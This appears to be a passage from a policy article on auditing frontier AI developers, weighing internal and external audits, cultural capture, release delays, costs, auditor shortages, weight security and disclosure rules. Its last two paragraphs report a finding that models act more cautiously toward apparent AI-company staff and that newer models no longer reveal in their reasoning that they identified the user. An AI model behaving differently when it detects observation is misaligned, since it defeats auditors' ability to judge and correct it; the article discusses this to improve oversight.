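Internal and external audits can help each other. Good internal records make an external audit cheaper, and an internal auditor can tell a reluctant manager that the external auditors will ask the same question. The external audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could support internal auditors in this way if they examine the internal auditors' work as well as the models. The same is true of the auditors whom, according to Stan, the accord's signatories have promised to hire by the end of 2026.

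In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish their findings. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because the evaluators would come to see the staff as colleagues. Anthropic could also remove sensitive material from their reports, though it couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Replacing the evaluators regularly might help, but Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors didn't keep them honest.

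### Objections and replies

For a frontier developer, delay is probably a bigger problem than the auditors' fees. Gomez and colleagues put the time between major releases at roughly 110 days, so a rapid review of six to eight weeks could take up to about half of it. Auditors can reduce the delay by examining test plans and security during development, leaving only the final model to check at the end. They can't remove the delay entirely, and a review that could never delay a release would do little to deter.

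Audits would be harder for smaller developers to afford. A company just above the $500 million revenue threshold in California's law would spend at most 0.12% of its revenue on an AAL-1 audit, but a start-up with no revenue might struggle to pay for one. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold could miss a very capable model, since some research companies have little interest in selling products. Other companies might stay small to remain exempt. Instead of being exempt, small developers could face a lighter review, with more required if it finds dangerous capabilities.

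There may not be enough qualified people to do these audits. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers and letting specialists work on several audits. They also note that many experts own shares in the companies they would audit, and would bar lead auditors from owning such shares. The same small group of experts moves between companies and government. Three people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law now work at Anthropic, at OpenAI, and at the state office that receives developers' risk summaries.

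Giving more people access to a model's weights increases the risk of a leak. At least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. Auditors can work in a "clean room", an isolated space where they can examine material but not remove it, and where the company can record what they do. Internal auditors have an advantage because they already work within the company's security. Since a company could use security as an excuse to hide bad news, Brundage and colleagues want an independent mediator to settle disputes over access quickly.

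Disclosure can make people less candid in internal audits. An engineer who knows that a regulator will read a report may leave out a doubt that colleagues needed to hear. Audit privilege makes this less likely, but it also keeps the findings secret. A law could instead require companies to disclose test results and decisions while letting auditors keep early doubts confidential. It could also reduce the penalty for a fault that the company found and fixed. These rules would make engineers less afraid of regulators, but someone suing the company might still be able to demand the confidential material, so some loss of candour seems unavoidable.

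Finally, methods for testing models lag behind the models. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. Internal auditors are such employees, so their tests may not show how a model behaves with other users. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had identified the user, but newer ones no longer do.

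Chiodo recommends observing models when they don't detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Until better methods exist, auditors have good reason to spend more of their time on systems and governance. They can check whether a test computer is cut off from the internet, and who must act if it isn't, without knowing whether the model behaves differently when observed.
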